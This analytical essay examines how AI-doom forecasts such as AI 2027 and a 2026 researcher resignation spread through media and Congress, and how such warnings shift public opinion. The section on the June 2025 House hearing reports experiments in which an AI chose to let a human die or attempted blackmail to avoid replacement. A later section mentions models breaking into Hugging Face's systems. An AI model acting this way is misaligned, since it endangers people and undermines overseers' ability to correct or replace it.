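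The argument fails at the fourth premise. An astronomer who discovered a large asteroid heading for Earth would also announce a date, describe the stakes as total and demand urgent action. These features follow from the astronomer's claim and are no evidence of why the astronomer believes it. The fifth premise has a related weakness. Even if fear of death first led someone to believe in AI doom, their arguments could still be correct, and the only way to find out is to examine them. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the "genetic fallacy".

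Resemblance to apocalyptic movements can still be evidence that a belief is baseless, if well-founded warnings are less likely to share the feature. Suppose 90 percent of baseless apocalyptic beliefs come with enormous stakes and a call for urgent action, and so do 80 percent of well-founded warnings of extinction. For someone who starts out thinking a belief is equally likely to be baseless or well founded, these features should raise the probability that it is baseless only from 50 to 53 percent. But if 60 percent of baseless beliefs have defenders who refuse to say what would change their minds, compared with 10 percent of well-founded ones, that feature would raise the probability from 50 to 86 percent.

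The figures are invented, but the reasoning shows how the comparison can be useful. People have announced the end of the world many times, so a listener who knows nothing else about a new announcement should begin by doubting it. The resemblance is also a reason to look harder for the biases Hughes describes, such as fatalism. The listener still needs to examine the claim itself, and after that the resemblance should matter much less.

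### What happens when a prophecy fails

Ahmed told Overthink that she was curious what people who gave the world three to five years would say after that, and whether they would have "some new excuse". Many people think the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter already answered this question in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). The book describes a small group led by Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Her followers expected a flying saucer to rescue them.

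Neither the flood nor the saucer came. According to the book, Martin then announced that the group's faith had saved the world, and members who had avoided publicity began looking for converts. The three researchers explained this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with events. Winning converts would ease the discomfort, because people feel surer of a belief when more people share it.

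In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly unsealed papers from the study and found that the group had been seeking converts well before the flood was due. After the flood failed to come, Martin recanted, the members soon gave up their beliefs and the group broke up. The researchers had also interfered with the people they were secretly observing. For example, they invented psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it.

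The book's most famous case therefore gives no support to the idea that believers cling harder to a prophecy after it fails. Some believers do persist after a failure. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When that did not happen, many of them left, but others reinterpreted the date and went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. We can't tell from either case what AI forecasters will do if AGI doesn't arrive when expected. Most of them have given a range of dates, and those who thought AGI would probably come after 2027 will have little to explain if it hasn't arrived by the start of 2028.

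### Valentine's proposal for 2028

In mid-2025 a long-standing member of the rationalist community who writes as Valentine published *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025). It proposes that LessWrong "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in 2025. Valentine compares the plan to a stop-loss order, which investors place in advance to sell a share if its price falls too far. If the community committed itself while it was calm, it would find it harder to explain away an unchanged situation in 2028.

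Valentine's post is about the community's mood, and Valentine didn't deny that AI was dangerous. Valentine compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever but is really a repeating loop. Each year, the end seems closer than it did the year before. As one possible explanation, Valentine suggests that many members carry distress from infancy that they had no words for at the time. On this account, they express it by describing the world as terrifying, and when others agree, they feel heard but not comforted, so they describe it in still darker terms.

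The most common objection was to the date. One commenter wrote that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so 2028 would be too early to test about 80 percent of the predictions people had registered. Valentine replied, "I honestly didn't know that"; he had heard almost entirely from people worried about the next few years. The exchange suggests that even someone who joined the community in 2011 could mistake its most widely publicised forecasts for its typical ones. Kokotajlo also replied, saying he had honestly believed in the *AI 2027* timeline.

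Another commenter had a median of 2030 to 2032 and expected to feel in 2028 that there were "probably only" a few years left. Someone with that median ought to feel this way in 2028 if nothing unexpected happens, but it also sounds exactly like the Shepard tone. A listener can't tell the two apart by how worried the person sounds, and would have to look up what the person predicted in 2025.

Another commenter argued that if AI in 2028 looked much as it did in 2025, that would be evidence for longer timelines but would reveal little about what superintelligence would do once it arrived. The obvious test is to build one and see, which the commenter compared to "pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded". Some earlier signs would be reassuring, the commenter said. For example, if algorithmic progress slowed even though programmers everywhere were using capable AI, that would suggest that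 AI can't improve itself quickly. METR's 2026 estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic is evidence in the other direction.

Other members objected that the post psychologised its opponents. One called this "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's term for assuming that people are wrong, without first showing it, and explaining how they came to be wrong. Another pointed out that people outside LessWrong also expect AI to threaten human survival, and that the emotional history of one forum can't explain their views. A third asked why, if the predictions were distorted, anyone should blame childhood distress rather than one of the many other things that distort forecasts.

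Valentine answered that the aim was to find and check signs that would show whether the theory was right. A sympathetic commenter suggested looking at how much members talk about exact dates, which matter more to people's feelings about doom than to most decisions about AI safety. If members talk about dates far more than their practical importance warrants, emotion is probably driving some of the talk. This is a sensible test, although a community might also talk about dates because they are easy to compare and bet on. The theory is only a guess, since nobody in the discussion offered evidence that AI safety researchers had unusually distressing childhoods.

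AI progress has since made the original condition hard to meet. Valentine never defined "basically like it does today", but AI systems were already far more capable by late 2026 than when the post appeared. A commenter's expectation that language models would stall before 2028 also looks mistaken. Deciding in advance when to reconsider is still a good idea, but the decision should depend on measurable conditions rather than a mood.

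### Telling a revised forecast from an unfalsifiable prophecy

A forecast can be falsifiable even if its date keeps moving later. In the invented forecast used earlier to explain modes and medians, the median year for AGI was 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the forecaster must drop the 24 percent chance they gave to 2026 and 2027 and scale up the remaining 76 percent to total 100. The median then moves to 2031 or beyond, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else. Without other evidence, an honest forecaster's median should keep moving later for as long as AGI doesn't arrive. The following checks are better ways to tell whether a forecast is falsifiable.

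A forecaster should say in advance what would change their mind, and by roughly how much. One participant in the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028* argued that 2032 or 2034 would be a better time to reconsider than 2028. Their reasoning was that AI companies can't keep increasing their computing power at the present rate forever, and growth will probably slow substantially by around 2030. If AI hasn't transformed the world a few years after that, longer timelines become much more plausible.

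The criteria also have to cover predictions that can affect whether they come true. Valentine foresaw that if *AI 2027* did not come true, people could say that the warning had worked. They might be right, but anyone who intends to use that explanation should say beforehand what would show that the warning had worked, such as a treaty or a measurable cut in spending on computing power. If none of those things happens and the disaster still doesn't occur, the forecaster can't claim credit for preventing it.

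Forecasters should publish comparisons of their old predictions with what happened, including the predictions that failed, and let outsiders check the results. Kokotajlo's group has done this for the early part of *AI 2027*. The predictions have to be specific enough to fail, because a prophet can also claim that events have confirmed a prophecy. A forecast could give a score on a named test by a named month, for example, while "AI will become more worrying by 2028" is too vague to grade.

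Someone who responds to evidence should sometimes become more worried and sometimes less. One commenter on Valentine's post made their first forecast in the mid-2000s, when they expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045. By 2018 they had moved away from that view because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet, but they returned to it after seeing the language models of the next few years. Kokotajlo has also moved his predicted dates both earlier and later.

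Counting revisions can mislead because their size also matters. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to a breakthrough within two years. Each uneventful month should lower that probability slightly, while a single striking result might double it. They could honestly revise downwards ten times for every time they revise upwards. It would be more suspicious if they raised their probability both when AI advanced quickly, because the danger was nearer, and when it advanced slowly, because developers were becoming complacent.

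Forecasts of when AGI will arrive do fairly well on these checks, but forecasts of what it will do are much harder to check. Few people who publish a p(doom) say what evidence would lead them to halve it. They could name results they expect to see before any catastrophe. For example, someone who expects AIs to hide their aims could predict how often researchers will catch models doing so in tests over the next two years, and whether new training methods will make this less common. A sceptic who puts p(doom) at 1 percent should make predictions on the same questions, since people can be just as stubborn about low estimates.

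## How forecasts and warnings reach a mass audience

Most people hear about a forecast from a newspaper, a video, a friend or a politician, and never see it in its author's words. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues, is the best-known account of how such messages change as they spread. It describes news of a danger as a signal that passes through "stations", which include scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and circles of friends. Each station selects part of the signal, interprets it and passes it on. A station can strengthen the message by repeating it or attaching a frightening image, or weaken it by leaving parts out or treating them as routine.

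People then act on the version of an event that reached them, and their response can matter more than the event itself. The usual example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody directly, but it led to stricter regulation and public opposition that cost the nuclear industry far more than the damaged reactor did.

Saying that a headline "amplifies" a danger implies that we know how large the danger is. We know this roughly for road accidents, because we can count the deaths. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so we often can't say whether a headline exaggerates the danger. But we can check whether the headline keeps the person, probability, date and conditions from the statement it reports.

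### AI 2027 from its launch to the vice president

Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* wrote a column about *AI 2027* on the day it launched, 3 April 2025. In the column, Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, criticized the forecast, which he did not think rested on scientific evidence. Some weeks later Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people had visited their website and that 166,000 had watched Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. Team members had also reached very different audiences through the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, the conservative host Glenn Beck's show and Lawfare, which covers national security law.

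The figures come from the authors, and they count visits to the website rather than readers. The PDF is 71 pages long, and many visitors must have left after the first few screens.

Some early retellings added objections. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the team underestimated both China and the gap between test scores and useful work. On the podcast *Risky Business*, the forecaster Nate Silver doubted that AI could manipulate people as well as the scenario describes, since good poker players avoid manipulation. His co-host Maria Konnikova, also a poker player, answered that avoiding it is easy in poker because everybody at the table expects it. Kokotajlo and colleagues enjoyed the exchange but pointed out that their forecast doesn't depend on manipulation. Another YouTuber recapped the scenario page by page, declined to give an opinion, and got 575 comments. Somebody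 else put a dancing anime girl in front of the scenario's information panel, and a San Francisco bar played the result at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour".

The story later reached a much larger audience through video. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, released a dramatised retelling called *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* on its channel AI in Context. The video drew millions of views. In this case the broadcaster was part of the AI safety community and wanted viewers to take the scenario seriously.

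Vice President JD Vance is the paper's most powerful known reader. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, interviewed him in May 2025, shortly after interviewing Kokotajlo on his podcast, and Vance said he had read the earlier guest's paper. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

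Vance's answer is close to the reasoning of the committee in the race ending of *AI 2027*. We can't tell whether he took the argument from the scenario, since it was already common in Washington. Evidently, though, a reader can finish a story about the danger of racing and still find the case for racing persuasive. Vance said he had read the scenario but didn't say he believed it. People who promote it often mention him, and listeners may wrongly conclude that he endorsed it.

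### Early coverage in Chinese

Chinese writers picked up *AI 2027* within a day. Nine articles, videos, posts and discussions from its first days online show that a message can spread quickly and still reach few people. When researchers checked, one Chinese video walkthrough had 105 views and a video excerpt from Patel's interview had 844. A blog post on the programming site Juejin had 24 views after two weeks.

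Several of the writers described the report as 76 pages long, although it has 71. People who counted the pages independently would be unlikely to make the same mistake, so the shared error is good evidence that some writers were copying others. A reader who found the scenario on several Chinese sites therefore risked counting the same account more than once.

The most widely circulated article was probably one that appeared on WeChat and then on two large news platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper. Its title said that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and that humans would become "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. The article gave the scenario's milestones month by month but removed everything about China, including the theft of the American model and the race that keeps the companies from slowing down. It kept some criticism, quoting Farhadi and Roose. It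 also reported that Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 70 percent, but when the *New York Times* published that figure in 2024, it was for AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity.

Other retellings made different cuts. The video excerpt covered the first four parts of Patel's interview and stopped before the sections on China and misalignment. One unusually thorough blogger discussed the race with China but followed the story only to October 2027, leaving out the slowdown ending. The little-read Juejin post was shorter but more faithful, and included both endings and the theft. Its author had labelled *AI 2027* science fiction, which may have made it safer to discuss. Outsiders can't tell whether cautious writers, editors or officials were responsible for the cuts elsewhere.

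A thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, attracted more interest than any of the summaries for which there are figures, perhaps because people had something to argue about. It drew about 155,000 views, close to the audience for Patel's interview at a similar stage, and at least 36 answers. Many answers objected to the portrayal of China as the villain. One person took the forecast more seriously because of Kokotajlo's record, and others dismissed it as half science fiction.

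### What reached Congress in June 2025

On 25 June 2025 a House committee on competition with China held a hearing about AI, recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, which he said showed humankind's last fight against "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He called this scenario a wake-up call for Congress and announced a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values.

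The hearing took place twelve weeks after *AI 2027* launched, but none of the opening statements mentions the scenario. Krishnamoorthi's images came from a 1999 film series and from a news report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. Those dates resemble the scenario's, but Anthropic had already given them to the White House in March, a month before *AI 2027* came out. The hearing shows that warnings were reaching Congress from several sources at once.

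The transcript also shows messages changing within minutes. Krishnamoorthi spoke of one scientist who wanted to build a bunker. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, then cited Krishnamoorthi and said that "the architects of these systems are purchasing remote bunkers", turning one scientist's wish into purchases by several people. Clark's forecast also became more definite. In his opening statement, he said powerful AI "could be buildable" by certain dates, but he later told the committee that "end of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive".

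The conditions attached to a research finding could also get lost in questioning. Krishnamoorthi asked about an Anthropic experiment in which an AI could let a human die to avoid being replaced, and wanted Clark to confirm that it had chosen to save itself. Clark replied that researchers create extreme, artificial situations to find such behaviour. "So the answer is yes", said Krishnamoorthi. Clark agreed, and Krishnamoorthi added "in this case", which partly preserved the condition. Representative Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about a similar test in which Anthropic's model Claude had attempted blackmail. After Clark explained it, Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better.

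Beall urged Congress to set up a classified programme to test for loss of control, and warned the country against being either "techno-optimist" or "doomers". But members and witnesses spent most of the hearing on competition with China, including chip smuggling, Chinese models and American leadership, and far less on whether anybody could control a superintelligence. The committee's subject was China, so the warning that any country might lose control of AI reached its members mainly as a reason to beat China.

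### A personal essay

*AI 2027* told a long story about fictional companies, but in two of the most widely seen AI warnings of 2026, a real person spoke about their own experience.

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, posted an essay of about 5,000 words on X called "Something Big Is Happening". It had more than 20 million views within a day and 65 million within two, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a reply posted while the essay was still spreading. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a reported total of more than 80 million. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, and one person can account for several views, so the number of people who read the essay is far below 80 million.

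Shumer addressed the essay to friends and family and compared the moment with February 2020, when few people had noticed the coming pandemic. The comparison is persuasive because readers remember that time and remember being wrong. But it assumes that the warning about AI will also prove right. People in February 2020 also worried about things that never happened, and a writer who picks the one warning that came true can make any other warning look like the next to come true.

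The essay was mostly about work and the speed of AI progress, not extinction, and audiences understood it differently. On CNBC, Shumer said his core message was that people in the workforce should start using AI and experimenting with it. Nahman had read it very differently. *The "world" according to AI pushers* describes how Nahman read the essay in bed with a tightening chest and understood it to mean that AI would soon make everyone's job obsolete. Nahman noticed the "whistle-blower's tone", and only afterwards learned that critics had accused Shumer of exaggerating the performance of his own models. Shumer also sells AI software, which readers who saw the essay through a friend's repost may never have learned.

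*Fortune* republished Shumer's essay and then ran a rebuttal, *Something big is happening in AI*, by Chilson and Frazier (2026). They agreed with Shumer that AI can now do long, complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and other conclusions irresponsible. The rebuttal did not spread nearly as widely on social media as the essay had.

### Coxon's resignation and its retellings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger leads the company's alignment research, and Marks leads its work on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.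 *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes all three, and their statements differ.

| Speaker | Outcome | Probability | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coxon, on what AI's makers believe | AI kills everyone | None given | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger, on his own view | AI kills everyone | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Marks, on what AI developers believe | Extinction or something similarly bad | None given | Possibly in the next few years |

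"By the end of the decade" means by about 2030, and "within the next decade" means by 2036. VandeHei and Allen print both phrases correctly, but their opening sentence says all three researchers warn that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026), which retells their article, also attributes the earlier date to all three. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses "within the decade" under its headline and "within the next decade" in its first sentence, as if they meant the same.

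The biggest change came in the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. Coxon had given no probability and Hubinger had not mentioned 2030, so the headline combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributes both to Coxon. The text under it gives Hubinger's estimate correctly. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, which Hubinger may not believe, his 10 percent chance by September 2036 would mean about 4.4 percent by the end of 2030. The headline's 10 percent by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 percent over the whole ten years.

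Large news organisations mostly kept the number. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and McGreevy's (2026) *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, for Fox Business, both include it in their headlines. The Fox Business article also gives the right period, but its title in browsers and search results is "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". Hubinger had written "I personally think", and "admits" makes his opinion sound like a fact the company had measured and concealed.

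Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, instead weakened the claim, reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction, a phrase that would cover even a chance of one in a billion. Further down, Scribner explains that "doom" can mean different things and that nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds, and quotes Hinton calling such estimates, including his own of 10 to 20 percent, a gut feeling. People who read the whole explainer learned more about what the number meant than they could have from most headlines.

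The conditions Hubinger attached to his estimate were the detail that news reports most often left out. He said that today's models pose little risk and that he worries about superintelligence created when AI improves itself. A short Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, included both points in two paragraphs, so lack of space is a weak reason for omitting them. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported the low present risk but dropped "more than" from the percentage and added "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's quoted post. The addition matters because someone who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction without safeguards, and thought good safeguards likely, would put the overall chance lower.

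Careful articles also dropped qualifications from the claims they reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sets out Coxon's argument well. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. But Hubinger had written that Anthropic did not "yet" have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, and Stanciuc summarizes this as the company having no plan and not being on a path to finding one.

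The Associated Press story, which ran as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), was milder. It reported that "some" people working on AI believed the technology could threaten human life by the end of the decade, mentioned that two employees agreed with Coxon, and left out Hubinger's number. It also said Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". X counts views rather than people, so the true audience was probably smaller, though still far larger than *AI 2027*'s in its first weeks.

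Officials and specialists changed the message further. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and used the resignation to support legislation, saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Security researchers returned to present incidents. Coxon had said that OpenAI models breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July helped push him to speak. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that such events had generally been security incidents and that better security might be a more achievable first step. Dinaburg admitted that alignment looked much harder. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring about thousands of AI agents working together against defences designed for human attackers.

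By November AI had become one worry among many in general talk of collapse. *The internet's latest obsession* (Walker, 2026) describes viral posts urging people to store food and water, and lists AI alongside war, health costs and unaffordable houses. The AI dangers Walker mentions are lost jobs, cyberattacks and engineered disease, not a misaligned superintelligence. Michael Mills, a University of Kent researcher who has studied people preparing for disaster for over a decade, told Walker that these people's fears are mostly a reaction to uncertainty in general. If Mills is right, a warning about AI may spread partly because people are already uneasy, and they may remember feeling uneasy better than they remember the warning itself.

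The personal warnings were easier for a mass audience to take in than *AI 2027*, because a resignation fits in a headline and readers can judge a person who gives up a job without understanding a model of AI progress. But the warnings carried less information. A reader who doubts the ending of *AI 2027* can look for the step that fails, whereas Coxon's posts mainly reported what he and his colleagues believed. VandeHei and Allen called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" while urging members of Congress to take them seriously. They were asking millions of people who had not heard of Coxon a day earlier to defer to his judgment.

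### Whether doom talk is publicity

Many people responded to these warnings by asking who benefits. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who fear superintelligence and people who celebrate it both assume AI companies are building something of almost unlimited power. They say this assumption makes the product look impressive, even when it comes as a warning, and draws attention away from surveillance, exploited workers and biased systems. Other critics add that frightening talk may raise AI companies' valuations and invite regulation that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

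Parts of the record fit this account well. Clark warned Congress about AI that blackmails people, then recommended tighter limits on chips for China, which would hurt Anthropic's competitors, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, which could bring Anthropic customers. In his essay, Shumer told frightened readers to use more AI, which his company sells. When Coxon resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to offer shares to the public, and Anthropic had long presented itself as the responsible choice.

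Other parts fit this explanation badly. Clark also asked for government testing that would apply to Anthropic's own models. Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt" and left the industry. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand, but he couldn't have counted on that. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the companies from building superintelligence, and Sanders's proposed ban would do the same. A company that wanted rules to protect it from smaller rivals would hardly ask for a law against its main project. Hall remarks that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's reply, and "we do not yet have a plan" seems unlikely to reassure a customer.

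Leaving a company doesn't always prove sincerity. Critics who leave can gain fame, book contracts and donations, and their motives are weak evidence about the motives of those who stay. But the view that warnings are publicity fits executives who also ask for sales or favourable rules much better than it fits people who give up money or demand a ban. Bender and Hanna's point about effects can hold even if everyone is sincere, because an honest warning can still make a product look powerful. Calling such a warning a trick would be wrong, and the warning might also be true.

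Some seemingly relevant evidence fits both explanations. Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Senior staff know more about unreleased systems, but they also tend to own more shares, so both sides could have predicted this. VandeHei and Allen say that dozens of insiders have sounded increasingly frightened in months of conversations. But those insiders were talking to journalists, whom a publicity campaign would also target.

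Private statements would be better evidence. If warnings are mainly publicity, executives should be calmer in private than in public. Coxon says many executives and senior researchers instead express fear privately and tone down their words for the press. He is one witness, but a lawsuit or official inquiry could reveal internal messages that would settle the question for particular companies. Emails planning a warning around a product launch or share sale would support Bender and Hanna's view, while emails in which staff tried to stop a colleague's warning because it might scare investors would count against it.

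Researchers could also compare the dates of warnings with those of funding rounds and product launches, and check whether companies that call for limits in interviews still lobby for them when a bill would restrict the companies themselves. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the investment boom, but an effect on investors, or the lack of one, doesn't reveal a company's motives. A company may try to profit from fear and fail, or may profit from a fear its staff sincerely hold.

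## What warnings do to public opinion

A warning can change people's minds even if the person giving it is insincere. Three studies measured the effect of warnings on opinion directly, using news headlines, a packet of articles and a public talk. Polls cover broader samples but seldom show why people hold their views.

### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, as some critics claim. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data.

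In each experiment, one group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about AI's present harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a fourth saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

In the first experiment, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and in the third they raised them by 0.25 points. These changes are small, about 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range. When people in the third experiment gave the same rating on a scale from 1 to 10, the average rose by 0.31 points, but this could easily have been chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

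Warnings did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The strongest sign of a distraction effect came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the same correction. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. People in the third experiment also thought AI was much more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, even those who had just read five headlines about catastrophe.

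The paper's title is a little stronger than its results justify, but a large distraction effect on readers now looks unlikely. The experiments don't cover other kinds of distraction. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, and extinction could take up more of both even if the public kept worrying about bias as much as before.

The wording of the main question matters more for the spread of AI doom belief. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Someone who learns from a headline that AI could escape human control might give a higher rating without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact. People rated the impact of a catastrophe about as high as that of present harms,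 which is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps they were answering each question with their general feeling about AI.

### A packet of severe warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' views. They compared 718 people who had read neutral articles with or without such language, and found little or no difference. To check that one session of reading could change opinions at all, they gave another 100 people a "Doomsday packet" of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Of these 100 people, 97 remained after a reading test.

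These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues found that the data fitted a change in views of safety testing about 37 times as well as no change. For views of AI's effect on society, the figure was about 147,000. These figures, called Bayes factors, measure how strong the evidence for a change is, not how large the change was.

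It is unclear whether reading the packet changed people's views on loss of human control, the subject closest to AI doom belief. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading to avoid repetition, but this made any change harder to detect, especially with only 97 people.

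The questions about safety testing also differed before and after reading, so readers may have sounded less confident partly because the second set was harder to agree with. The question about AI's effect on society was identical both times, so that result is more trustworthy. But Hou and colleagues tested only whether the Doomsday readers' answers changed, and did not compare that change with the change among people who read the neutral articles. Some readers may also have guessed what the researchers expected.

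A frightening text about one danger evidently doesn't make people more pessimistic about AI in every respect. The evidence favoured little or no change in the readers' views on whether AI will replace human workers, and on how much responsibility its users and developers bear when it causes harm.

### A book event at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

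Survey respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" by choosing one of seven bands, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band before the event to the 60–80 percent band after it.

The change in the median overstates how persuadable the audience was. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band, the average rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent. The median moved a whole band because the person in the middle of the ranking was near a boundary between bands.

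Estimates rose most among people who said they had known only a little about the subject. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their average estimate rose by 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the 32 who had already heard or read a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates. However, the survey asked about earlier knowledge only after the event, so someone who had just heard a striking new argument might have concluded that they had known very little before.

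The audience also became more confident in their estimates. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17 to 28 percent, and newcomers' confidence rose most. Kestin and Soares consider this consistent with people updating their beliefs and gaining clarity. We would also expect it if people had listened to a confident speaker for an hour without an equally well-prepared opponent. A confident estimate isn't necessarily a high one, since someone can be completely confident that the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent.

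The study has no control group, so we can't tell how much the answers would have changed if the same people had attended a talk on another subject and retaken the survey. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Before it began, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll that used the same wording, 70 percent of US voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey, only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did. In addition, 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If the least persuaded were the most likely to skip it, the result is too high.

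The audience was told to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers are probably higher than the audience's overall p(doom), which would allow for government intervention. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, in support of an argument he has spent years making. He and Kestin acknowledge this and list most of the other problems, but an independent researcher should repeat the study with a different speaker and a control group.

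### How the question changes the answer

In a hypothetical group of 100 people with settled views on whether AI will wipe out humanity, 30 give it no chance, 30 give it 2 percent, 20 give it 10 percent, 12 give it 40 percent and 8 give it 80 percent. Their average estimate is about 14 percent. They feel "concerned" at 2 percent or more, see a "moderate risk" at 10 percent or more, and call extinction "likely" only above 50 percent. One pollster could truthfully report that 70 percent of them are concerned about extinction, another that 40 percent see at least a moderate risk, and a third that 8 percent think it likely.

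People can reasonably be concerned about something unlikely, which is why they insure their houses against fire. A poll about concern therefore can't measure how many people believe in AI doom.

Real polls on AI and extinction differ just as much. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were, if at all, that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 7–11 April, it put the same question to 1,000 adult citizens and also asked how likely that outcome was. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick from a list up to three causes of extinction they thought most likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026.

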